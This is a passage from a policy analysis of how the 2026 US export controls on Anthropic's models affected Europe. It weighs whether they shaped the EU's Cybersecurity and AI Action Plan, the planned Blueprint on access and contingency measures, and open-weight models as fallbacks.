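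The administration's best answer is the order itself, whose section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. But the section does not ban licensing either, and the order's general provisions leave intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Conner calls the export controls on Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order, but legally they probably were not, because the Commerce Department claimed to be using its separate powers over exports. This is worse for developers than a contradiction would be, because the order would not protect them from another letter like Lutnick's.

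Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit system without authority under an existing or new law, and that the courts would quickly have stopped it. That helps explain the appeal of an informal request. OpenAI's agreement gave the government what a permit rule would have in this case, without a court having to decide whether such a rule was legal.

Conner is largely right about the most capable models in June and July. In both cases, officials got a developer to withhold a model from the public until they were satisfied, and they helped decide who could use it in the meantime. The word "licensing" may even overstate how formal the process was, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and usually some way to appeal, and OpenAI's would-be customers had neither. Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, but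 he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

It is less certain how well the description fits releases after the summer, because the framework is secret. This would be easier to judge if a developer had refused a request and released its model anyway. OpenAI complied, so the GPT-5.6 release doesn't show whether the government would have forced it to comply.

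In October, Conner asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters particularly to Europe. If it does, evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute will have to wait for access until a model is on sale, or at least until the US government has finished with it.

### Later models

The available evidence does not suggest that Europe faced another delay with OpenAI's later models. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra soon after its release in September. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announce the rollout of GPT-6.1 Terra across paid plans in an entry dated 26 October, which mentions neither a government request nor a separate European date. The entry says availability can depend on a user's region, so some Europeans may not have got the model that day. ENISA did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, which may have been another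 delay, but neither Anthropic nor the US government has publicly attributed this to a request from Washington.

A delay under the framework would be hard for the public to notice. If a developer held a model back everywhere while the US government reviewed it, Europeans and Americans would get it on the same day, without knowing how much earlier they could have had it.

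## Whether the US blocks caused the EU plan

The US blocks did not cause the European Commission to promise the Action Plan. On 19 May, 24 days before the Commerce Department's order, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that she would present a list of actions on AI and cybersecurity. The blocks may have sped up the plan, though no public document shows a change of date. They probably led to one sentence in it about losing access to a model, and perhaps to some of its other wording.

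The US blocks and the EU plan may both have been responses to Mythos, which had alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels since April. Bertuzzi writes that the model's abilities prompted the US export controls, and he presents the plan as the Commission's answer to the risks of such models. If he is right, the plan might have looked much the same even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. Reporters understandably linked the two, since the Commission published the plan six days after Fable 5 came back, while OpenAI was still limiting access to GPT-5.6.

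### The promise of 19 May

Virkkunen made her promise at the end of a debate on the EU's cybersecurity. According to Agence Europe, she said she would present the list "in the coming weeks" to strengthen Europe's preparedness, and would work with partners who shared the EU's values. The Parliament's research service also records that members debated preparedness for advanced AI systems at that month's session (EPRS, 2026).

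The European Conservative reported that the Commission planned to present a cybersecurity strategy "before the end of the summer". The article seems to be about the same debate. It discusses Mythos and dependence on American models at length but does not mention an American order, so it was probably written before 12 June.

The plan Virkkunen presented in July also resembles what she said in May. In it, the Commission repeats her calls to make full use of existing EU law and strengthen European capabilities, and the chapter on "like-minded partners" covers the international part of her promise.

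The June order might have persuaded the Commission to produce something more formal than the "list of actions" Virkkunen had promised. She could have kept that promise with a speech and a web page, without a formal communication to the Parliament and the Council. Nothing public rules this out, but The European Conservative was already describing a strategy, and four political groups had asked for one in the May debate, so the order added to good reasons the Commission already had for writing a formal document.

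That pressure began before the debate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) dates it to the launch of Mythos in April and says it came from member states and other EU institutions. The finance ministers' requests for access in early May fit this account.

The European Commission cites CERT-EU's warning of 21 April twice in the plan, but the citations don't establish that the warning prompted the plan. The first supports a statement that organisations can already use available AI, including open-source models, to strengthen their defences, and the second gives the warning as an example of the advice that ENISA should publish. The Commission evidently found the warning useful, but it could have decided to write a plan for other reasons and cited the warning afterwards.

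More of the plan's contents come from the Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June. China Daily's *EU proposes 'technological sovereignty' package to boost digital autonomy* (2026) lists two proposed laws, one on cloud computing and AI and one on chips, along with an open-source strategy and a roadmap on digitalisation and AI. The Commission took its definition of frontier AI from the package, as well as the basis for its open-source repair campaign and the idea of a European fund that would buy large stakes in technology companies. The package came nine days before the US order, so these parts of the plan cannot be reactions to it.

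International work on the subject had also started before the order. On 8 June the European Commission (2026) welcomed a declaration by the G7's cybersecurity working group, which called for coordinated action on AI among other subjects. Roccia writes in *A view from Brussels*, a commentary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the plan follows that declaration. She adds that the plan builds on a call to action from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

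### How 7 July became the date

It is harder to say whether the order made the Commission work faster. The Bavarian business association vbw lists planned Commission decisions, based on the Commission's own announcements. For 7 July, the 27 May version of its *Geplante Vorlagen der EU-Kommission* (2026) lists a report on strategic foresight, a plan for affordable housing and a strategy for livestock farming. The Action Plan does not appear on that day or any other up to 22 July, where the list ends. By 6 July, the Action Plan was on the next day's agenda, together with the livestock strategy, according to I-Com's *Digital, sustainability and health. The Brussels’ weekly agenda in a nutshell* (2026).

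The Commission therefore seems to have announced the date during the 40 days between those two documents. The order came on the sixteenth of those days. The plan's absence from the May list is consistent with two explanations. The Commission may have originally meant to publish in September, in which case the order could have brought the plan forward. Or Virkkunen's staff may always have aimed for early July but not yet booked a slot when the list came out, eight days after her promise. "Before the end of the summer" fits a September date well enough, but "in the coming weeks" fits July better. The plan came exactly seven weeks after the promise, which is not suspiciously fast given that wording.

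The Commission had other reasons to publish before August. Its enforcement powers under the AI Act would begin on 2 August, which Virkkunen mentioned when she presented the plan. The Parliament was also meeting in Strasbourg that week, normally its last full session before the summer break. In May the commissioner had promised members a list, and she probably wanted to deliver it before they left.

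The statement most often cited as evidence that the US blocks hastened the EU plan comes from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. It wrote after the plan's release that the temporary export controls had "added urgency to those discussions", referring to European governments' months of worry about access to the best models. In the same sentence, it named Europe's wider push for technological independence as a second source of urgency. It cites no official and does not say that any date moved. Its claim is plausible and probably true of the debate about access, but that debate could have become more urgent without the plan arriving sooner.

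Officials' statements from June do not mention speeding up the plan either. The Commission's first reaction was about discrimination, according to the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On 15 June Virkkunen called on Washington to cooperate, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Xinhua quotes her as saying that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". When she asked for speed that day, she was referring to the Tech Sovereignty Package rather than the July plan.

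If the order had made the Action Plan urgent, it is mildly surprising that Virkkunen did not announce that the plan would come sooner. She had already promised it in public, the Commission could adopt it without anyone else's approval, and doing so would have been an easy way to show that Europe was responding. But she was writing a short social media post three days after the cut-off, and the Commission may not have settled its timetable.

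Even proof that the Commission moved the date forward after 12 June would leave some doubt about why. It could also have hurried because of the public launch of Fable 5 or the American agencies' warning about Mythos. Both happened in June and concerned attacks rather than loss of access.

### Traces of the order in the text

The Commission does not mention the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mythos, Fable or the June order anywhere in the plan. It does mention other countries. For example, it cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute and refers to a joint initiative with France and Germany on frontier AI.

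Diplomatic caution could explain the missing names. ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5 and another US block was possible, so the Commission had little to gain from criticising the US government or Anthropic in an official document. But caution doesn't explain well why so little of the plan concerns cut-offs. The Commission could have discussed the loss of foreign models at length without naming anyone. It would also have wanted most of the plan's nine key actions even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

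Much of the plan's text on access fits Anthropic's decisions in April better than the US government's in June. The Commission complains that some providers limit access "to manage risks of misuse" and do not explain how they choose which organisations get access. This describes Project Glasswing better than the government's export order, which excluded all foreigners and so involved no selection among them. The complaint in the plan's introduction about "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" is more ambiguous. It could refer to Glasswing, to the unpublished list of American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, or to the approval of GPT-5.6's first users.

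The order's influence is clearest in the plan's sentence on contingency measures. These measures will set out what the EU does if access to a model is "restricted or withdrawn by a provider or a third-country authority", where "third-country" means outside the EU. Europeans already had some reason in May to worry about a foreign government restricting access, because the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. But the US government had not yet taken a released model away from European customers. After 12 June, anyone drafting a European policy on access to AI would almost certainly have had Fable 5 in mind when writing that a "third-country authority" might withdraw a model.

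This makes it likely that the order influenced the sentence, although a drafter who didn't know about the events of June could also have written it. Anyone planning for the loss of a foreign service would consider the obvious possibility that the provider or its government might cut it off.

The sentence could also be a late addition. It comes in the last paragraph on the Blueprint, after the Commission has explained the guidance's purpose, criteria and legal status. Neither the summary of the Blueprint among the plan's key actions nor Virkkunen's description of the guidance on 7 July mentions contingency measures. But writers often put emergencies at the end and leave them out of summaries, so this is only weak evidence.

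The other passage that may reflect the US blocks is in the chapter on building European models. The Commission warns there that Europe will otherwise remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Macron and Aura Salla had both used the same image after the June order, and the Commission may well have picked it up from them. But the image is common, and the Commission had already made the paragraph's argument for investment on 3 June, so the order at most gave it a better example.

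The Commission gives a separate origin for at least one action, the Grand Challenge, which it describes as an answer to calls for action against offensive AI. A footnote links to a public letter supporting such a challenge. The challenge addresses the slow repair of flaws, which has little to do with a block on foreign models.

A draft from before 12 June would show which of these passages were added later, but none seems to have leaked. The final text alone doesn't show who added a sentence or when. Some sentences could have been written in response to the order, but most of the others can be explained without it.

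### What Virkkunen gave as the reason

On the day of the announcement, the Commission justified the plan by the risk of attacks. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* begins with models that can both protect people and harm them, then turns to the danger that attackers could use software flaws to attack infrastructure. Immediately afterwards, Virkkunen said that "the Commission's response has been immediate", which in context meant a response to dangerous models. She did not mention the June order, the United States or Anthropic.

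The European Commission's press release also began with the misuse of AI to find vulnerabilities and automate attacks. *The EU adopts an Action Plan on AI risks and cyber threats* (Cuomo, 2026), a report on the press conference for the Brussels news site Eunews, does not mention the blocks. Roccia, who followed Virkkunen's presentation to the Parliament, calls the plan a "direct response" to the abilities of the latest models. These accounts all depend on what Virkkunen and her department chose to emphasise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were based on separate investigations of the plan's origins.

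She still raised access in the first of her three priorities, which was that models with strong cyber skills must be safe and that "Europeans must have access to use them". Under the third, she said that Europe could not rely only on non-European solutions for capabilities critical to its security. She had said something similar before the cut-off, so this was not necessarily a comment on it. In the article on the May debate, The European Conservative reported her as acknowledging that Europe did not want to remain dependent on defence tools developed by others.

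Virkkunen may not have given all her reasons, and she had the same diplomatic grounds for silence as the drafters of the plan. But she had commented openly on the cut-off on 15 June, while it was still in force and the relationship was more strained. If she had seen the plan mainly as an answer to the blocks, she could have said so in July just as politely. Her silence is therefore some evidence against a large role for the order, but little evidence about a small one.

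Members of the Parliament were freer to talk about dependence. Bertuzzi reports that in the debate on 7 July, Salla argued that Europe's dependency was "not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they run on. Bart Groothuis warned organisations that hackers with the latest models would test their systems and try to put them out of business. Roccia found broad support for the plan across the parties and a continuing dispute over whether digital sovereignty requires deregulation or better enforcement of existing rules. Both subjects had already come up in May.

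Among the press accounts, The Record comes closest to a causal claim. It places the plan amid concern that Europe's access to frontier models "depends entirely on foreign powers", and explains the contingency measures as a response to a provider or foreign authority cutting off a model, "as the United States did". The comparison helps explain why such measures might matter, but The Record doesn't attribute it to anyone in the Commission. Like the "nach" ("after") in the dpa-AFX headline, it supports only a connection in time and subject. Reporting based on a draft of the plan or an interview with someone who wrote it could have provided stronger evidence.

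### Which documents would settle it

The plan's successive drafts would be the most useful evidence. Before the Commission adopts a communication, the department in charge normally sends a drat to other departments for comment, and the versions and comments stay on file. If the words "third-country authority" first appeared after 12 June, that would be nearly proof that the order shaped the plan, especially if a comment beside them mentioned Fable 5. If they were already in a draft from early June, the Commission was planning for a government cut-off before one happened.

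Finding out whether the order hastened the plan would require the Commission's internal planning records from May and June. A change in the planned date from September to July, made after 12 June, would support the claim, while a July date set before the order would all but refute it. Minutes of the meetings where the commissioners' senior staff prepared the decision might also include the reason for any change.

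The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) shows that the Commission and ENISA were due to present the plan to the member states' cybersecurity experts on 20 July. Government delegates could ask at the meeting what the Commission had in mind when it wrote about withdrawn access, and a national government's notes might record the answer. Such notes would be weaker evidence than a draft, because by then officials were explaining a finished text.

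EU citizens and residents can request these documents under the EU's rules on public access. The Commission can refuse to release documents if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making or harm international relations, and it would be most likely to black out passages such as comments about the US government in the margins of drafts.

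## The planned EU guidance on access and on cut-offs

The Action Plan mentions withdrawn models in only one sentence, in its outline of the Blueprint, the Commission's planned guidance on access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published a draft or opened a public consultation, so outsiders can judge only the outline, which is about a page long.

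The European Commission is preparing the guidance with ENISA, mainly for AI companies. It is meant to explain how a company can choose European users for a powerful model and give them access safely. But the Commission says the Blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers".

### Who would qualify, and on what terms

The Commission wants criteria for different kinds of organisation, and gives EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers as examples. It does not mention software makers or open-source maintainers. This is strange, because they have to repair the flaws, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing largely with such organisations.

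The outline does not define a European organisation either, so it is unclear whether a British security company that protects a Dutch port would qualify. The British technology industry's trade association, techUK, warned in *EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the plan's emphasis on sovereignty could sideline companies from outside the EU, though it found the chapter on like-minded partners somewhat encouraging.

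Even a narrow definition would leave many candidates. The NIS2 Directive alone covers far more organisations than the roughly 200 that were in Glasswing in June. The Commission has not explained whether it, ENISA, the member states or the provider would decide who gets access first, for example a Polish hospital or a Portuguese water company.

The Blueprint should also set security conditions, so that access does not create "undue risk". A thief who steals a hospital's login to a powerful model gets the same access as the hospital, and outsiders got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restrictions. The Commission has not yet listed any conditions, but ENISA's talks with Anthropic give some idea of what they might cover. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said that the two sides first needed a framework "guaranteeing secure access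 to the model". According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times, they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. A provider wants to monitor how people use its model to catch misuse, but a public agency does not want a foreign company to see its unrepaired flaws.

The Commission plans a "mechanism to streamline the provision of access" for organisations that qualify. This could be a shared application form, a list of approved organisations or an office that passes requests to providers. The outline doesn't specify which, and it sets no time limit, only the aim of avoiding "undue delay".

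Providers should use the same mechanism to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, though the plan does not specify how early. European officials would compete with American ones for this information, since Anthropic has already promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models.

Organisations with access to the same model would also share what they learn. This could save a lot of work. One electricity company could, for example, tell another which kinds of warning usually turn out to be false. But attackers would want to steal any list of unrepaired flaws, and providers may have their own confidentiality terms. The Commission has not explained what the organisations could share.

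### Contingency measures

In the outline, the Commission writes that the Blueprint "should include contingency measures" for a cut-off, but uses "will" for the access criteria. The Record and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* (2026) both use the firmer "will" for the contingency measures too.

The plan gives no example of a measure, and its wording is broad enough that a single meeting would count. Under the same wording, ENISA could send out an alert, keep a list of substitute models it has tested, or collect the names of organisations that urgently need access back. The Commission could also raise the matter with the foreign government.

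It is also unclear what would trigger the measures. The June order clearly would have, because a foreign government made a provider withdraw a model that Europeans were using. The limited release of GPT-5.6 is a harder case, since most Europeans had never had the model and so did not lose access to it. ENISA's lack of Mythos 5.1 in September is harder still. If the measures cover only models already in use, a provider or government could keep Europe behind without triggering them, by never giving it the newest version.

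### Buying access together

In the same paragraph, the Commission also says that when Europeans need timely access to frontier AI "for general use", it will explore with the member states whether they could pay for it jointly. One option is joint procurement, in which several public bodies buy under one contract, as EU countries did with Covid-19 vaccines. The idea has no budget or date, and the Commission left it out of the plan's nine key actions.

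A joint purchase would help small countries and public bodies with little bargaining power. It would not have solved the main problem in the spring, which was getting permission to use the models. A large bank or a national agency could easily have paid for a search like Anthropic's scan of OpenBSD if Anthropic had given it access. A large European contract might have helped more with Anthropic's supply of computing power, which had reportedly worried US officials, by paying for extra capacity.

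The comparison with vaccines also shows the weakness of the idea. Vaccines that have been delivered remain available whatever the exporting country does next, but a customer cannot store access to a model that runs on the provider's computers.

### A grid operator on 12 June 2026

Suppose an electricity grid operator in Austria receives Mythos 5 on 9 June. The operator and its figures are invented. Four security specialists use the model to check the software that controls the operator's substation switches. By the evening of Friday 12 June, the model has flagged 60 possible flaws, of which the staff have checked 12. The model stops responding at about 4 a.m. Vienna time on Saturday.

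Without preparation, the staff spend Monday finding out whether this is a technical fault. They then have to choose another model, get their lawyers' permission to send sensitive code to a different company, and connect the new model to their test systems. This takes ten working days, during which the 48 warnings remain unchecked.

Published access criteria would have helped mostly before that weekend. An operator of critical infrastructure would have been an obvious candidate. If Anthropic had followed European criteria in April, the Austrians might have had two months with Mythos Preview and checked more of their software by June. They might also have kept the older model after the order, as some American members did.

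Good security conditions would not have kept Mythos 5 running, because the four Austrians were foreign persons under US export rules however carefully they guarded their login. The paperwork could still have been useful with the US government. Anthropic was allowed to apply for licences, and on 26 June the Commerce Department reopened Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. If the EU had already had a list of vetted operators, Anthropic and the Commission could have asked the department to add them. The department might well have refused, as it refused Britain's request for an exemption.

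Early notice would not have helped the operator that Friday, because Anthropic itself had only a few hours' warning. The Commission is asking providers for notice of planned access programmes. With such notice, the operator would have known about the launch on 9 June but not about the shutdown.

Sharing knowledge would have helped the Austrians more. A Danish operator that had already tried an older model on similar software could have told them on Monday which of their 48 warnings that model could check.

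Contingency measures could have made the largest difference after the cut-off. Suppose the operator had tested a substitute in May, obtained its lawyers' approval and saved the model's findings every night. ENISA sends an alert on Saturday, and the staff start work with the substitute on Monday afternoon. The interruption falls from ten working days to less than one. The substitute is weaker, so it may misjudge some warnings and miss flaws that Mythos 5 would have found.

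A joint purchase contract could not have obliged Anthropic to break US law, but it could have provided for a refund, continued access to the older models and help moving to another supplier. A contract with a second American company would have worked in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models, but it would not protect against an order that covered both companies.

The access mechanism would have become useful on 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Europeans. With agreed terms and a vetted list, the company could have restored the operator's access within days. ENISA had neither when the order came, and it waited until September for access.

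### The AI Act as bargaining power

Since 2 August, the Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act that range from asking a provider for information to having a model withdrawn. These powers exist to protect the EU from dangerous models, and none of them obliges a company to supply a model. A provider that properly assesses its model's risks and then declines to sell the model to an Austrian grid operator, for example, has not broken those rules.

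The Record describes the powers, together with a market of about 450 million people, as the EU's way to pursue its interests while it has few strong models of its own. A large market gives a provider reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. But the most severe penalty would take the model away from the Europeans who want to use it, so the threat becomes less believable the more Europe depends on the model. The threat is also weak against a company that has not yet released anything in the EU, because the company can delay its launch.

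The Commission has limited means to carry out a threat. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people. It adds that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help competitiveness, while the US increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

The Commission hinted in May that it might use the law to get Mythos. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access to the model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. When ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, however, Regnier credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic", Techzine reported. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency that uses Mythos under a negotiated agreement, while the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on these models. There is also no public sign that the Commission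 used its new powers. The Next Web therefore seems wrong, or at least premature, to treat ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the Act at work.

They would have been of little use in June even if they had been in force. To comply with a formal request for Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to give the model to foreign officials without a licence. The company would have had to choose between a possible European fine and criminal penalties in the US.

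The AI Act may help more as an incentive. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. The Commission wants the Blueprint to support the code by identifying further measures. A company that admitted European users on the Blueprint's terms could then cite this as part of its safety work. That would reward the company for using European criteria, but not for admitting many Europeans. The code even gives providers a respectable reason to hold a model back, the practice that led European governments to ask for help with access.

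### Cooperation with Washington and other partners

Only the US government could have lifted the legal bar in June, and European leaders asked it for an exception. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models despite the ban on foreigners, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued at a lunch with technology executives that shared access was in the two sides' "mutual interest" because their financial systems are interconnected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). It is a good argument for banks, since an attack on a large European one could quickly cause losses in New York.

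*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders' joint statement of 17 June was more modest. They promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The trusted partners scheme remained under discussion, and in July the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that nobody had announced concrete progress on it. By then the order was no longer in force, which removed the most pressing reason to agree on exceptions.

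Virkkunen said on 25 June that the EU had recently held separate talks in Washington about the restrictions, according to 李's *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系*, a Chinese article based on American press reports. The US had meanwhile offered the EU a declaration on an AI partnership. The one-page draft covered regulation that favours innovation, joint work on developing and exporting AI technology, and investment. The reported text did not promise to keep American models available to Europeans. Some member states feared that the US would use the partnership to promote its own AI products, but the EU still confirmed on 25 June that it had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Relations were still complicated on 12 November, when Euronews published *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

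The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause another cut-off. The group would build on a commitment in the EU–US trade framework to seek mutual recognition of cybersecurity rules. The article argues that no credible export control regime for frontier AI can work without allies such as Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. This argument is convincing for chips but not for a model that runs on an American company's computers, because the June order worked within hours without any ally's help. Europe's place in the chip industry is better understood as bargaining power. Unlike the Blueprint, it gives the US a reason to consult European governments.

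The US government could also reassure Europe on its own. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, notes that the brief shut-off increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, and looks to Washington to calm European fears of being cut off. A published rule on when the Commerce Department would cut off allied users, and how much notice it would give, would protect a grid operator better than European guidance could. In June the department instead kept the option of requiring licences again.

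The Commission hopes the Blueprint will become a basis for work with partners. In the Action Plan it also promises to raise frontier AI in the G7, with NATO and in a network of evaluators coordinated by the UK's AI Security Institute, and to encourage structured talks between governments and developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a European access process could clash with an American one, which would mean two sets of paperwork for AI companies and a longer wait for defenders. The risk is real, and the Commission will find it hard to avoid because the US government has not published its own framework. The center also suggests that the Blueprint, among other measures, could reduce Europe's reliance on the US for access to frontier models. This is less convincing, because guidance on getting into American programmes may make that reliance more orderly but would still leave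 Europe using American models.

### How far the work had got by December

ENISA (2026), published on the day the Commission presented the plan, offers national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers a first set of recommendations for facing "machine-speed threats". The agency intended to expand them with the member states and align them with the Action Plan. The recommendations concern defence and are not a draft of the Blueprint.

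At that point ENISA had not yet worked with Mythos. Bertuzzi wrote in July that European authorities and ENISA had already gained restricted access through Glasswing, but Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) dates ENISA's access to September, which agrees with the Commission's confirmation. By then ENISA also had access to OpenAI's models, so it could compare the two providers' terms while it helped write the guidance.

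In August, the Commission still wrote on its web page about the plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it would develop the Blueprint. In September, Techzine reported that the Commission and ENISA were working on it. They may have shown drafts privately to member states or AI companies since then. The deadline is 31 December, and the Commission could still meet it because it can issue guidance without a vote in the Parliament or the Council.

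Anthropic opened its October programme for security professionals without waiting for the Blueprint. The Blueprint now has to persuade companies to change criteria they already use, or help European applicants meet them.

### Paperwork or a plan

Bertuzzi reports that critics see the Action Plan as a typical EU reflex "to generate paperwork rather than solve complicated problems", though he names none of them. The Blueprint fits that description better than most of the plan does, because it deals with access to products that the Commission does not control and it cannot be enforced.

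The Commission's defence begins with the need for "clear and transparent conditions", a phrase from its press release. ENISA's long negotiation with Anthropic supports this. With standard terms for secure handling and monitoring, the next agency might negotiate access in weeks. Such terms would not have helped the European banks waiting in April and May, because they were waiting for Anthropic to choose them.

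Virkkunen's argument for enforcing existing law instead of writing new law is sound for two other problems, dangerous models and slow repairs, because existing laws already address them. A new EU law on access could perhaps oblige companies that sell in Europe to treat European customers fairly, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding those sales.

Cooperation with partners is the part of the Commission's case that most directly addresses the cause of the June cut-off, but it is also where the Commission has achieved the least. The Blueprint tells providers how to grant access, but providers do not always decide. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, argues that the Trump administration now dictates which companies can use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That was a fair description of late June. If it happens again, even perfect European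 criteria would be addressed to providers who do not make the decision.

Preparing for a cut-off needs much less cooperation from abroad. ENISA can test substitutes and keep a list of emergency contacts, and a grid operator can practise switching models, without permission from Anthropic or the Commerce Department. The Commission could publish detailed instructions for these preparations in the Blueprint, which would be more useful if it gave them more than a paragraph.

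## Open models, European models and the money to build them

A substitute model protects a grid operator from another cut-off only if nobody abroad can withdraw it. European organisations can already get this protection by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, though such models are weaker than the best American ones. The European Commission also wants Europe to build its own frontier models, which would cost far more than the EU has promised so far.

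### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded model

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so Anthropic can cut off access to it. With an open-weight model, users copy the files that hold its parameters to a computer and run the model with a separate program, which is usually free. It can run without internet access, and it will keep working if the developer goes bankrupt or a government forbids further downloads.

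AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists two further advantages. The user's data never goes to the developer, and the developer cannot change or retire a model that users rely on. An operator that ran its substitute this way would not have to send sensitive code to another company, so it would not need its lawyers' permission to do so.

But only the copy is safe, and if the developer stops publishing its models, or its government makes it stop, the copy becomes outdated while attackers move on to newer tools. Large models also need expensive hardware. Mistral Large 4, the strongest European model, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte of memory, several times what a single AI chip holds. A small hospital would probably have to rent the computers, and if it rented them from Amazon, an American company could cut it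 off again.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

In July AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, though AISI had fewer of these simulations and considers them weaker evidence. The open models AISI tested in 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

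Models released only months apart can differ greatly in ability. Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6, which came out just two months earlier, in February. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, made part of it. AISI tested the model with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Commerce Department. In their assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step company attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. But it wrote no exploits that could run an attacker's own code for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for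 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks across several systems, whereas GLM-5.2 had stalled after the early stages. However, it solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set. The gap between open and closed models may also have stopped narrowing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry estimates that the later GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two organisations measure the gap differently.

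Most of these tests measure the ability to attack, but defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, built its Cyber Index to test those defensive skills. A model gets a program's source code and has to find the flaws, reproduce some of them and write patches that do not break anything else, but it never has to write a working exploit. In results that Mistral published in late October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57%, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%, Mistral Large 4 51% and Kimi K3 41%. Mistral included no leading closed model, so the results do not show how much a user would lose by switching from one to these fallbacks.

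One comparison with closed models favours the open ones. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports tests on 100 deliberately flawed web systems. The models cannot see the source code and must prove each step of a break-in. By 25 November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 systems solved, while the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12. But the benchmark is small and omits Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the ones Europe would most need to replace.

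Evidence on repairs is less encouraging. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on one software-engineering test. CAISI had written that test, and no model could have seen it in training. A model repairing a company's own control software would face a similar task, because that code is not public either.

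Open models are much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for the American model Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs make up for some of DeepSeek's weakness, but somebody still has to check what it reports, and weaker models tend to raise more false alarms.

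In June 2026 an open model would hardly have helped, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed online throughout and both were probably better than GLM-5.2. Open models would be a useful fallback if a wider order covered every strong American model at once.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral put Large 4 into public preview in early October and released its weights at the end of the month. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) emphasises that companies can run the model on their own computers and servers. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure.

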